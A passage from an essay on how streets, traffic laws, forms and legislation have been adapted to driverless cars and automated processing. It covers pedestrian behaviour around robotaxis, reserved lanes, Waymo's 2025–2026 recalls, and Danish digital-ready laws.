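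To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the time and annoyance of waiting for a car to pass count as 1 unit of harm to a pedestrian, and a collision counts as 1,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000. On a street where one human driver in 200 would fail to stop, the average harm from stepping out is 5 units, so a sensible pedestrian waits. If driverless cars fail to stop only once in 100,000 times, the average harm is 0.01 units, and the pedestrian has no selfish reason to wait.

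In mixed traffic, how long pedestrians should wait depends on whether they can tell driverless cars from the others. If they can't, they should keep waiting until just over 80 percent of the cars are driverless, because the average risk is above 1 in 1,000 until then. If they can recognize a driverless car by its roof sensors, they can step in front of the first one they see. Drive.AI painted its test vans bright orange so that people would notice them, which may also have helped people identify the vehicles that were safest to delay.

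The result depends heavily on how much people fear a collision. If pedestrians count a collision as a loss of a million units instead of 1,000, the limit is one in a million, and even the car that fails once in 100,000 times is too dangerous to step in front of. The argument therefore applies only to very reliable cars, and only once pedestrians believe they are reliable.

Passengers would be the first to suffer. If a car passes 30 people who want to cross, and each stops it for ten seconds, the trip takes five minutes longer. The passengers and the company would then have a reason to demand that the city keep pedestrians back. In the example above, if a fine costs a pedestrian 50 units, police would have to catch about one crossing in 50 to make waiting the better choice. With human drivers, the danger was enough to make pedestrians wait, so the city needed no police for this. Better cars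 can therefore increase the demand for accommodations, although improving a system normally reduces it.

Millard-Ball lists measures a city might take to keep traffic moving, such as removing crosswalks, putting fences along sidewalks and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. A city could also accept slower cars, give its center to pedestrians and have passengers get out at the edge of it. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a third outcome from his article, in which people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still yield to human drivers.

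He doesn't treat pedestrian supremacy as a disaster, and neither would many people in the cities of 1910. The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925 let pedestrians stop traffic with a raised hand, but nobody tried it because nobody believed that drivers would stop. Pedestrians could use that right if cars reliably stopped.

### What people do in front of driverless vehicles

According to the Los Angeles Times, pranksters in 2018 routinely stepped in front of Waymo's cars, moved away and stepped back again. This shows that some people enjoy annoying a new machine, but it doesn't test the model's prediction that ordinary people in a hurry will stop waiting for driverless cars.

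The closest observations of pedestrians come from trials of slow shuttles before 2023, and they mostly contradict Millard-Ball's prediction. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2023) observed 330 people near driverless pods in a London space that only pedestrians and cyclists had used before. At the crossing point, more people set off without waiting than in earlier studies of ordinary vehicles, but nearly half of those who didn't wait changed course and went behind the pod. When a pod approached head-on, 95 percent of people moved over for it, as did 73 percent when it approached from behind. Hulse concluded that the prediction "was not borne out" but added that people might grow bolder with experience.

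Hulse's figures also show that people made way for the pods without being asked. Before the pods arrived, most people walked or cycled in the middle of the space or spread out across it. When a pod approached, they moved to the side. Hulse notes that moving aside once hardly matters, but that doing so for many pods on one trip could become a nuisance.

For *Interact or counteract?* (2022), De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues filmed two automated shuttles at five places along a 1.2-kilometer route in Oslo. They saw little bullying by pedestrians or cyclists and few signs of change over time. But unlike the vehicles in the model, the shuttles often didn't yield. At pedestrian crossings, they failed to give way in 26 percent of encounters at one site and 50 percent at another. When turning right, they cut in front of cyclists going straight ahead in 38 percent of encounters. The study therefore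 leaves untested the prediction that people will learn to exploit vehicles that always yield.

De Ceunynck and colleagues also doubt that chicken is the right model. They think most road encounters are closer to a Leader game, in which letting the other person go first is the second-best result, better than both waiting. This makes giving way less humiliating, but it doesn't remove the incentive that Millard-Ball describes, because in either game someone who knows the other side will yield does best by going first.

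Human drivers may already be taking advantage of driverless cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 lane changes by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 meters in front of the others. A similar difference remained when they compared only vehicles traveling at similar speeds.

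The drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo cars' caution, or they may simply have judged, correctly, that these cars brake well. On the whole, they weren't reckless. Gaps under five meters were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent, and in more than 90 percent of the Waymo cases the gap wasn't shrinking when the driver entered the lane. The finding may not carry over to pedestrians, because they risk much more than drivers do.

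Companies can respond by making their cars less likely to stop, an option Millard-Ball doesn't list. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes Waymo cars in San Francisco becoming more assertive and less patient with pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that didn't stop for him at crosswalks. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

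This changes the system, but it works partly by changing how people behave. A pedestrian who has seen a few cars go past without stopping will wait for the next one, even if its software would have braked in time. The company then gets the shorter trips that fences or fines might have given it, without a vote by any legislature.

### Jaywalking laws after 2020

As driverless cars spread, several American states and cities relaxed their pedestrian laws. In March 2021, Virginia barred its police from stopping people just for jaywalking, according to Planetizen's *California Set to Decriminalize Jaywalking* (2021). Kansas City repealed its jaywalking ordinance that May, and Nevada decriminalized jaywalking the same year. California's Freedom to Walk Act took effect in January 2023. Before then, crossing outside designated intersections could bring a fine of up to $250, according to The New York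 Times' *Soon, Jaywalking Will No Longer Be a Crime in CA* (2022). Denver followed in 2023 and New York City in 2024.

The main reason for these changes was policing. Santos, Lutzker and Griswold (2026), in *Jaywalking in California*, found that police disproportionately stopped Black pedestrians for jaywalking. They think wide roads with few crosswalks, especially in neglected neighborhoods, encourage people to cross in the middle of the block. Opponents of repeal argued that police should still be able to discourage dangerous crossings while pedestrian deaths were rising. Disability Rights California's *Racial Justice, Pedestrian Safety Fuel Jaywalking Debate* gives an estimate of 7,485 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2021, the most in four decades. The figures Santos and colleagues analyzed end in 2022, before California's law took effect, so they can't show whether the law made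 crossing more dangerous.

Waymo has been running its taxis in San Francisco under California's more lenient law, so a driverless service evidently doesn't need strict jaywalking laws to operate, though it might run faster with them. Police in California can still act when a crossing creates an "immediate hazard". That exception could cover fewer crossings as cars improve, because stepping in front of a car that will certainly stop in time is arguably rude but not hazardous. A law written for human drivers might therefore permit more and more of the behavior that Millard-Ball predicted.

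In Britain, the same dispute began over the word "jaywalkers." In June 2025, as the government announced plans to speed up trials of driverless vehicles, the head of a company developing them said that London had seven times more jaywalkers than San Francisco. Adam Tranter (2025), in *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*, replied that Britain has no such offense and that people there may cross where they like. Tranter, a former walking and cycling commissioner for the West Midlands, objected to treating ordinary behavior as a fault in the system. But the remark may have been describing what the company's software has to learn, and Tranter wants the company to improve that software.

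He called a British jaywalking law "hopefully far fetched" and worried more that street design could gradually restrict walking. A new offense would need a public debate in Parliament, but a new guardrail or a missing crossing can each pass as a minor traffic improvement. The government expected driverless vehicles to add £42 billion to the economy by 2035, which gives companies and officials a reason to clear obstacles out of the vehicles' way.

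Even some people who want pedestrians to change their behavior don't expect the law to make them. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay sympathetic to driverless taxis, considers having the cars film offenders so that the city can fine them automatically, but concludes that this will never happen in the West, given privacy laws and the recent repeals. It recommends social pressure instead, such as a loud alarm when someone blocks a car, or a remote operator telling the person over a loudspeaker to step away.

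Using a loudspeaker on a driverless car to embarrass pedestrians would resemble Lefferts's use of whistles in Los Angeles. The whistles made people on the sidewalk look at the pedestrians, who went back to the curb. But those pedestrians also had good reason to think that the next car might hit them. If everyone expects the driverless car to stop, the loudspeaker would have to rely on embarrassment alone.

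## Do driverless vehicles need lanes and roads made for them?

For much of the twentieth century, engineers who wanted driverless cars planned to build the guidance into the road, with wires under the pavement for cars to follow. Public demonstrations of wire-guided roads continued into the late 1990s, according to *The long, winding road to fully automated cars*, a history posted on the forum MetaFilter. In 2004, the American military research agency DARPA held the first of three contests, with millions of dollars in prizes, for vehicles that could find their own way. The industry that grew out of those contests mostly built cars to use existing roads, although Volvo was still promoting magnets in the roadway in 2014.

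### Ng's list and Templeton's rule

In 2016, two years before he asked pedestrians to be considerate, Andrew Ng argued in *Wired* for changes to roads. He was then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and he wrote the piece with his colleague Yuanqing Lin. Highways Magazine reported their view that "modest changes" to infrastructure were essential and that trying to make the cars drive like humans was "not feasible". The cars of the time had no blind spots, but they couldn't reliably interpret a construction worker's hand gestures or tell the color of a traffic light with the sun right behind it. The Christian Science Monitor's *The success of autonomous cars* agreed that there was little point in making them imitate human motorists.

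Ng wanted construction crews to log changes to a road before making them, and he wanted police officers to have a more reliable way to give cars commands. He also asked for better lane markings, a more reliable way for cars to learn the state of traffic lights, and tools to help people understand what a driverless car was about to do. In *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, Brad Templeton, who worked with the delivery robot company Starship, went through this list and objected to the thinking behind it. His "first law of robocars" was to improve the car to match the world and never ask the world to change for it.

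Templeton's reasons were practical. A car that depends on changed roads can run only where somebody has changed them, and its maker has to wait for other people to do that. Cities change slowly, while software developers often solve a problem much sooner than anyone expects. His example was traffic measurement, which seemed to require sensors all over the road network until drivers downloaded the navigation app Waze. The example doesn't fully support his case, because Waze works only if many drivers change their habits. But they did so because the app was useful to them, and nobody had to change the roads.

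The clearest disagreement was over lane markings. According to Templeton, Google's car located itself using a map of the road's texture, so cracks and ragged paint helped, while smooth, perfectly painted roads made this slightly harder. He thought cameras would probably solve the traffic light problem too. A car that moves only after confirming a green light won't run a red one, although it may hold up traffic. If a city controls its lights from a central computer, the car could also check with that computer in the rare cases when it can't see the light. If the car didn't recognize an officer's gestures, it could call a remote operator.

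Templeton agreed with Ng about construction and had made the same proposal himself. A crew could use a phone app to report a closure when it put out cones, and old phones fixed to construction machines could report any machine that stopped on a road for long. But he insisted that cars must still be able to detect the cones and machines themselves. He and Ng therefore disagreed less about what to build than about what a car may depend on. Closure reports are useful to a car that can also detect cones, but it would be dangerous for a car without that ability to rely on them.

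Some of Templeton's readers made a better case for changing roads than Ng's list does. One argued that very small changes could save enormous amounts of research, and that teaching cars the last bit of human skill would eventually cost more than replacing the few roads that still required it. Another imagined a street that falls outside a car's operating domain at sunset, and suggested that a connected traffic light could bring the street back into that domain. Templeton replied that people might then decide the cars weren't safe anywhere without such equipment, which would leave the cars with 1 percent of the usefulness and saving 1 percent of the lives.

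His reply is stronger against general requirements than against the sunset street. If the city never installs that light, the company loses an hour of service a day on one street, whereas a rule requiring new equipment on every road would stop nearly all its service until thousands of local governments had acted. The United States has about four million miles of public road. If the equipment cost $10,000 a mile, a figure invented for illustration, equipping every road would cost $40 billion and equipping the most useful 5 percent would cost $2 billion. Freeways and freight routes are therefore the natural places to try it.

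### What governments have built

In 2020, Michigan announced that the company Cavnue would develop a corridor for connected and automated vehicles along about 40 miles of Interstate 94 between Detroit and Ann Arbor. A three-mile pilot stretch opened in 2024, with sensors on roadside poles to monitor traffic and send information to vehicles. Ordinary drivers could still use the lane, so the pilot can test whether the sensors work but not whether automated cars need a lane of their own.

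In March 2025, Japan began giving automated trucks priority in one lane of about 100 kilometers of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays. The country is short of truck drivers, and long night trips between the same few depots are among the most predictable kinds of driving.

China has put more of its effort into communication between roads and vehicles. In 2024, the government chose 20 cities and city groups for pilots that connect cars, roadside equipment and cloud computers. A roadside camera can show a car what is around a corner, where the car's own sensors are blocked and better software would not help. But the car gets this help only at corners with the equipment, so it must still be able to approach other corners safely without it.

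The American approach costs much less. The Federal Highway Administration added a part on automated vehicles to the 2023 edition of its national manual on signs and road markings. The suggestions include lane lines six inches wide on freeways, where four had been common, and continuous markings where traffic enters a work zone. States can ignore these suggestions. Wider lines also help people see the lane on a wet night, so they are useful even in a state without driverless cars.

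### When a reserved lane pays

A reserved lane takes space from everyone else, so its value depends on how many cars can use it. Suppose a freeway has three lanes that can each carry 2,000 cars an hour, and 5,400 cars an hour want to use it, which leaves room for 600 more. The state then reserves one lane for automated cars and requires them to stay in it. That lane can carry 3,000 cars an hour because automated cars can follow each other more closely.

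| Share of cars that are automated | Cars in the reserved lane (holds 3,000) | Cars in the other two lanes (hold 4,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540 | 4,860 | Other lanes 860 over capacity |
| 40% | 2,160 | 3,240 | Everyone fits |
| 70% | 3,780 | 1,620 | Reserved lane 780 over capacity |

If *p* is the automated share, the ordinary cars fit when (1 − *p*) × 5,400 is at most 4,000, so *p* must be at least about 26 percent. The automated cars fit when *p* × 5,400 is at most 3,000, so *p* can't exceed about 56 percent. At a share of 10 percent, 860 ordinary cars are queuing after an hour, and the last driver waits about 13 minutes beside a lane carrying less than a fifth of its capacity.

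Letting automated cars use any lane removes the upper limit. When 70 percent of cars are automated, the 780 that don't fit in the reserved lane can join the 1,620 ordinary cars in the other two lanes, which have plenty of room. The lower limit stays because ordinary cars still can't use the empty reserved lane.

Even between the two limits, the reserved lane doesn't help more cars get through, because all 5,400 already fit on the road without it. It starts to help only when demand passes 6,000 cars an hour. At 6,500, three ordinary lanes fall short by 500. A reserved lane then makes room for every car if between 38.5 and about 46 percent of cars are automated and those cars must stay in it. That range is narrow, and a state has to paint the lane now without being able to choose how many people will buy automated cars.

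The gain also depends on automated cars following each other closely. A lane with 3,000 cars an hour has one car every 1.2 seconds, compared with every 1.8 seconds in an ordinary lane. If automated cars are more cautious than people and leave 2.4 seconds, the reserved lane carries only 1,500 cars an hour. At the original demand of 5,400 cars an hour, it then overflows when about 28 percent of cars are automated, barely above the 26 percent at which it stops congesting the other lanes.

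Some of the gain would come without a reserved lane, because an automated car in ordinary traffic can follow more closely when the car ahead is also automated. If 43 percent of cars are automated and mix at random, this happens for about 18 percent of all cars, and three unreserved lanes carry about 6,400 cars an hour. Reserving one lane would raise that to at most 7,000, so the reservation itself would add at most about 600 cars an hour, rather than 1,000.

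Given these figures, Japan's choice to reserve the lane at night makes sense. If only 2,000 vehicles an hour use the road then, they fit in two lanes even when none is automated, so reserving the third delays other drivers very little. By day, the same rule could cause the 13-minute queue.

American robotaxis are far below these shares. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 each covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The whole fleet would supply the example freeway with only 50 minutes of traffic.

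### Robotaxis in ordinary traffic

Waymo's cars share ordinary lanes with everyone else, and they were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By Waymo's count, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

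An independent study supports the direction of this result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Companies must report crashes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers had to filter the data. They removed about a quarter of the reported crashes as duplicates, off-road events or not really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), and then kept only the kind that people usually report. They couldn't make the same comparison for Waymo's main competitors, which don't release their driverless mileage.

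The results varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The Austin result probably rests on few miles, since Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2025. Still, a large safety advantage in one city evidently doesn't guarantee the same advantage in another.

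This record is good evidence for Templeton's view and against the claim that driverless cars would work only if cities rebuilt their roads for them. A company can run a large taxi service without reserved lanes or special markings, and its cars can crash less often than human drivers on the same streets.

But Waymo still chooses where to drive. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89 percent of its driverless miles through June, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest. None of these places gets much snow, so Waymo's record there doesn't show whether a taxi service could cover its costs if it couldn't operate on snow days. One of Templeton's readers, who lived with harsh winters, had raised that question. Even before the November ban, Waymo had opened freeway service in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving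 cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Maps also limit where driverless vehicles can operate. In the method Templeton describes, people drive the roads, software turns the recordings into a map, and human reviewers sort out whatever the software can't interpret. He argues that mapping any road costs less than altering it, and takes less time because no town council has to approve. A map is a system-side improvement because it doesn't change the street or require anything of the people on it. But as with an accommodation, the company has to pay again in each new city and when the streets change.

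Templeton thought a mismatch between map and road would be very rare and easy to detect. A car that detected one could rely on its own driving ability, ask a remote operator for help or pull over. This plan matters most in construction zones, because a work crew can make an accurate map wrong in an hour.

### The closed freeway lanes

Ng put construction and police commands at the top of his list in 2016, and Waymo's recalls ten years later concerned both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, in June 2026, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides and resumed them after taking corrective action. Its cars then had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to the recall papers that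 Rivers cites. None of these incidents involved a crash or injury, so comparisons of crash rates don't include them.

Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one for every 250,000 rides at Waymo's usual volume. The rate per freeway ride must have been higher, since most rides don't use freeways. A passenger would hardly notice a risk that small, but a road worker in a closed lane has only the cones for protection if a car drives in.

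Three Waymo cars entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame in early November, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from freeways because of both incidents and the failure of the measures that followed similar incidents on May 18. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

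California thus required the company to adapt, rather than the people working on the road. It could have accommodated the cars instead by requiring every crew to log its closures, as Ng and Templeton both suggested. Waymo could then have routed its cars around the closure near Burlingame, even if they had misread the cones. Logging would be cheap, and navigation apps could use the same data to warn human drivers. It wouldn't have helped with the traffic break, because officers set those up on the move and nobody could have logged it in advance.

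A rule requiring crews to log each closure would also change who is responsible when something goes wrong. At present, a car that enters a marked closure is at fault. Under the rule, a company could argue that a foreman forgot to open the app, and workers' safety would depend partly on their own paperwork. Templeton's condition that cars must detect the cones anyway prevents this if regulators enforce it. A state could require the reports and still hold the company responsible whenever its car enters a closed lane.

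The second recall concerned people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall, without requiring police departments to adopt new gestures or carry transmitters.

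Waymo had no such remedy for closed lanes at the end of November. Rivers reports that it was still working on one and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo now drives only on other roads, although Templeton, in his reply to Ng, had called freeways the simplest roads apart from their speed and noted that many companies once planned to drive nowhere else.

### Stopped school buses in Austin

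In 2018, Ng defended asking people to adapt to driverless cars, citing as one example how drivers had learned to take care around school buses. Waymo's cars, however, have driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Austin and Atlanta. This is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo said it had a software fix in place by November 17, 2025, and it filed a recall the next month. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

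Rather than wait for a software fix, Austin's school district asked Waymo in November 2025 to keep its cars off the streets while buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the company could show that the cars would stop for the buses. This would have restricted the cars rather than accommodated them. Waymo kept operating during those hours, which include some of its busiest.

The violations continued, and on November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after the date of the fix. The cars have had almost a year since then to encounter school buses, so the number of violations per encounter may still have fallen. But the software was supposed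 to end the violations, and it hasn't. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

A school bus's lights and stop arm are already about as standard and conspicuous as anything on the road, and human drivers need no additional signal to obey them. The district could add radio transmitters to alert nearby cars when a stop arm is out, but it would have to equip and maintain its whole fleet for the benefit of a taxi company. Any car that came to rely on the radio signal would also be most dangerous near a bus whose transmitter had failed.

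## How were forms, documents and laws rewritten for automatic processing?

People have changed paperwork to suit machines much more than they have changed streets, partly because a new form costs far less than a new road. Driverless cars have mostly had to operate on existing streets.

Suppose a mother writes to her city to ask for help with the rent and explains that her daughter moved back in after Easter but spends most weekends at her father's. The official who reads the letter has to decide whether the daughter belongs to the household. If the city instead sends a form with a box for the number of people in the household, the mother has to decide, and the city's computer receives a 1 or a 2.

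A form therefore moves interpretation from the reader to the person who fills it in. The mother may interpret worse than the official would, because she doesn't know what the city counts as a household. But she does it for free and before her answer reaches the computer.

In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), the computer scientist Philip Agre contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The surveillance model is based on the image of secret police watching people go about their usual business. In the capture model, an organization rearranges people's activity so that computers can track it in real time. Someone breaks the activity into basic units and works out how people may combine them, which Agre compares to writing a grammar. The organization then gets people to work in those units and record each one.

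For example, a courier who used to hand over a parcel and drive off now scans it, chooses one of six outcomes and photographs the doorstep. If she leaves a parcel with the man repairing the roof, she has to pick the closest outcome, and she may eventually stop leaving parcels this way. In *Changing Places* (2001), Agre presents capture as a reconstruction of how systems analysts traditionally worked. On that account, capture is a normal part of bringing computers into a workplace, similar to enveloping but applied to routines instead of rooms.

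### Postal codes, checks, passports and Graffiti

In the early 1960s, machines couldn't read most handwritten addresses, and postal clerks had to memorize which streets and towns belonged to which route. The United States introduced the five-digit ZIP code in July 1963 so that clerks and, later, machines could sort by number. The Post Office promoted it with a cartoon mailman, Mr. ZIP. People sending personal letters never had to use the code, but bulk mailers soon had to sort their mail by code before handing it over.

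Machines eventually became able to read handwriting. When they could not read an envelope, they sent a picture of it to a worker who typed in the address. The Postal Service had 55 centers for this work in 1997 and two by 2013. People still write ZIP codes, though, because the codes help to catch misread town names and because insurers, shops and statisticians use them for other purposes.

A signature or rubber stamp could cover the account number on a bank check, making it hard for a machine to read. In the 1950s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute, working for Bank of America, had the numbers printed in magnetic ink. Their machine sensed the magnetism of each numeral, so it could read the numbers even under ordinary ink. The numerals got their odd, blocky shapes because each had to produce a distinct signal. Banks had filed many accounts by name, so they also had to give their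 customers account numbers.

Customers, however, still wrote the amount by hand. A clerk read it and typed it onto the check in magnetic ink. From the 1990s on, software took over much of the reading. The banks kept the work of interpreting the handwriting, which they could have shifted to customers, for instance by making them write each digit in a separate box.

Governments redesigned passports so that computers could read them, which changed how some travelers' names are spelled in them. Each country had used its own layout and often its own alphabet, so a computer at the border couldn't reliably find a traveler's name. In 1980, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, published a standard for a machine-readable strip, which in today's passport booklets is two lines of 44 characters. The strip allows only the letters A to Z, digits and a filler character,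 so a Dane called Søren Østergård becomes SOEREN OESTERGAARD. A name that doesn't fit in 39 characters is shortened. If an airline clerk types "Ostergard", the traveler may have to explain why the spellings differ.

The strip also makes misreadings easy to detect. The birth date 12 August 1974 appears as 740812, and the computer multiplies these digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1. The results add up to 49 + 12 + 0 + 56 + 3 + 2 = 122, whose last digit, 2, follows the date on the strip. If the scanner mistakes the 1 for a 7, the total becomes 140 and the check fails. Newer passports also have a chip, but border machines usually read the strip to get the key that unlocks it, so adding the chip has made the strip harder to abandon.

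Palm, a maker of handheld computers, asked its customers to change their handwriting. Apple's Newton, released in 1993, was designed to read ordinary handwriting and became famous for its mistakes. Owners of the Palm Pilot, released in 1996, instead learned an alphabet called Graffiti, in which they drew each letter in one stroke. An A lost its crossbar, and a T became a line across and then down. Lifting the pen ended the letter, so the software didn't have to detect where one letter ended and the next began. When Scott MacKenzie and Shawn Zhang tested Graffiti in 1997, people got 97 percent of the letters right after five minutes of practice and did as well a week later.

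Better recognition played at most a small part in the end of Graffiti, Palm's one-stroke alphabet for writing on its devices. Xerox had patented a similar alphabet and sued in 1997. After a court ruled against Palm, the company switched in 2003 to a version closer to ordinary letters, some of which took two strokes. Small keyboards and then touchscreens soon replaced handwriting for most people. Graffiti was also easy to give up because each owner could do so alone, whereas a country that dropped the machine-readable strip from its passports would strand its citizens at other countries' borders.

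### Danish laws for automatic administration

Laws can be hard for a computer to apply. The Danish agency for digitization has explained which laws suit automation by contrasting the state pension with social work, as Plesner and Justesen (2022) report in *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*. A computer can do much of the work for the pension because it depends mostly on facts the government already has in its registers, such as age, citizenship and residence, whereas social work depends on professional judgment.

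In January 2018, all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that, from July, new laws should suit digital administration. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* lists seven principles, including simple rules, shared definitions and the reuse of data from public registers. Ministries must explain in each bill whether they followed the principles. The parties wanted objective criteria only where "no professional discretion is required", and they named the welfare of a child as a matter for judgment. Gøtze (2024) writes in *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* that the agreement binds the parties politically but not legally.

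The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) illustrates how to replace a discretionary rule with one that anyone can apply by counting. Its example replaces "majority of the year", which officials may have to interpret, with "more than 250 calendar days per year". This changes the rule's meaning, because someone who spends 200 days in a place has been there for most of the year but would fail the 250-day test. Keeping the old meaning would require a number like 183 days. With either number, applicants can check the rule against a calendar but can no longer argue that their case deserves an exception.

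The agency also gives a real example, from a 2015 bill on debts to public bodies. When the state owes money to someone who is in debt to it, it can keep the payment and reduce the debt. The bill allowed this without first hearing the debtor or checking their finances, although debtors could object afterward through a fast procedure. In 2012, the tax authority made almost 900,000 such deductions, worth about 6.2 billion kroner. If it had needed to hear every debtor first, it would have missed many payment deadlines.

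The national tax tribunal decided only 132 complaints about these deductions in 2012 and fully or partly upheld four. That is a reasonable argument for skipping the hearings, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm because it leaves out debtors who didn't understand the deduction, didn't know they could object, or needed the money that week and couldn't wait for an answer.

Lawmakers sometimes rewrite a law because enforcing it depends on a fact that a machine can't observe. Danish cities restrict older diesel trucks, buses and vans, and cameras now read license plates and check them against the vehicle register. The cameras can identify a vehicle but not its driver, so Parliament made the owner responsible for a violation unless the driver accepts responsibility (Danish Agency for Digital Government, *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready*, 2021). The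 cameras also made windshield stickers unnecessary, a change the transport industry had wanted.

Denmark changed its law to make up for bad data on debts owed to public bodies. Olsen reports in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone* that the records of individual debts were incomplete and inconsistent, and that debts to different bodies came with different fees, rights of appeal and powers to withhold wages. An automated collection system called EFI failed, and Gøtze puts the cost of dismantling it at about 1.5 billion kroner. A later law let the authorities apply standard assumptions to doubtful records and postponed the expiry of those debts. Otherwise, the authorities would have had to give up a lot of money or check millions of debts by hand. The law also meant that debtors remained liable for longer because of errors in records they hadn't kept.

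The policy has changed new laws more than old ones. Among the bills that ministries sent to the Danish Agency for Digital Government for comment, the share that followed the principle on automated processing rose from 9 percent in 2018–19 to 31 percent a year later. Most of the senior officials interviewed for the agency's evaluation said their ministries hadn't systematically reviewed existing laws. Half of the interest groups and researchers surveyed thought the policy had helped at least somewhat to protect citizens' legal rights during digitization, and a third thought it had helped little or not at all.

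Gøtze accepts that digital-ready laws can make administration faster and more uniform, but objects that they may be too simple to fit people's lives, a problem he calls "squareization". Officials can gradually adjust how they apply a flexible rule, whereas a badly chosen number stays in force until parliament changes it. The argument is strongest for decisions such as taking a child into care, which the parties to the agreement exempted, and weakest for a pension age, which was already a number before computers existed. Most of the dispute concerns rules between these extremes, and Gøtze complains that the agreement gives too few examples to settle it.

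It is also unclear who decides how much judgment to remove. Plesner and Justesen interviewed 19 people involved in or affected by the policy. A legal adviser told them that software developers, faced with an expensive rule, tend to ask "Can't we just change the law a bit". The adviser also described a system that produced unlawful results, probably because everyone involved thought someone else had checked the law. *From discretion to algorithms* describes a related problem, which is that software was supposed to take over routine work, but the state has to create more of that work for it by removing judgment from its laws. This is an example of what Agre calls capture, with the statute serving as the grammar.

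### Limiting the model at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year, did not wait for a new law. From 2017, its own laboratory built machine-learning models to find missing signatures, suspicious registrations and other problems. Some of these models were too complex for anyone to explain how they reached a result. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied eight of the projects between 2018 and 2020 and found that staff made the models usable mainly by limiting the models' inputs and actions. This closely matched what Robbins had proposed in theory.

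One model classified documents as signed or unsigned. When an outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document, because it was trained only on scans and photographs of black-and-white papers. The laboratory then added a filter that passes only pictures of documents to the model. The filter keeps the model inside its operating domain without requiring anything new from the companies.

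The staff also controlled what the models learned by retraining them at intervals, with case workers checking the results, instead of letting them learn continuously from incoming cases. This took time, but it let case workers say when an old pattern no longer held. One case worker recalled a run of fraud among bakeries. Other departments wanted the machine to find more cases exactly like it, although the people involved had since moved on to selling flowers or making computers.

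Poor photographs were a problem even for documents designed for machines. To read identity documents, the laboratory used PassportEye, a program that looks for the machine-readable strip. People had photographed their documents in any light and against any background, and the program did very badly at first. Staff found that it was sensitive to the image's angle, so they used software to rotate each image until the result improved. They could instead have told applicants to retake their photographs, which would have been an accommodation to the program.

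Case workers made the final decision wherever a model's output affected a company. If someone asked why the authority had rejected a document, the case worker could answer that she had looked at it and found no signature, so nobody had to explain the neural network. Case workers could also change how certain a model had to be before it flagged a case, or switch off a model that was no longer useful. These options helped staff accept the models.

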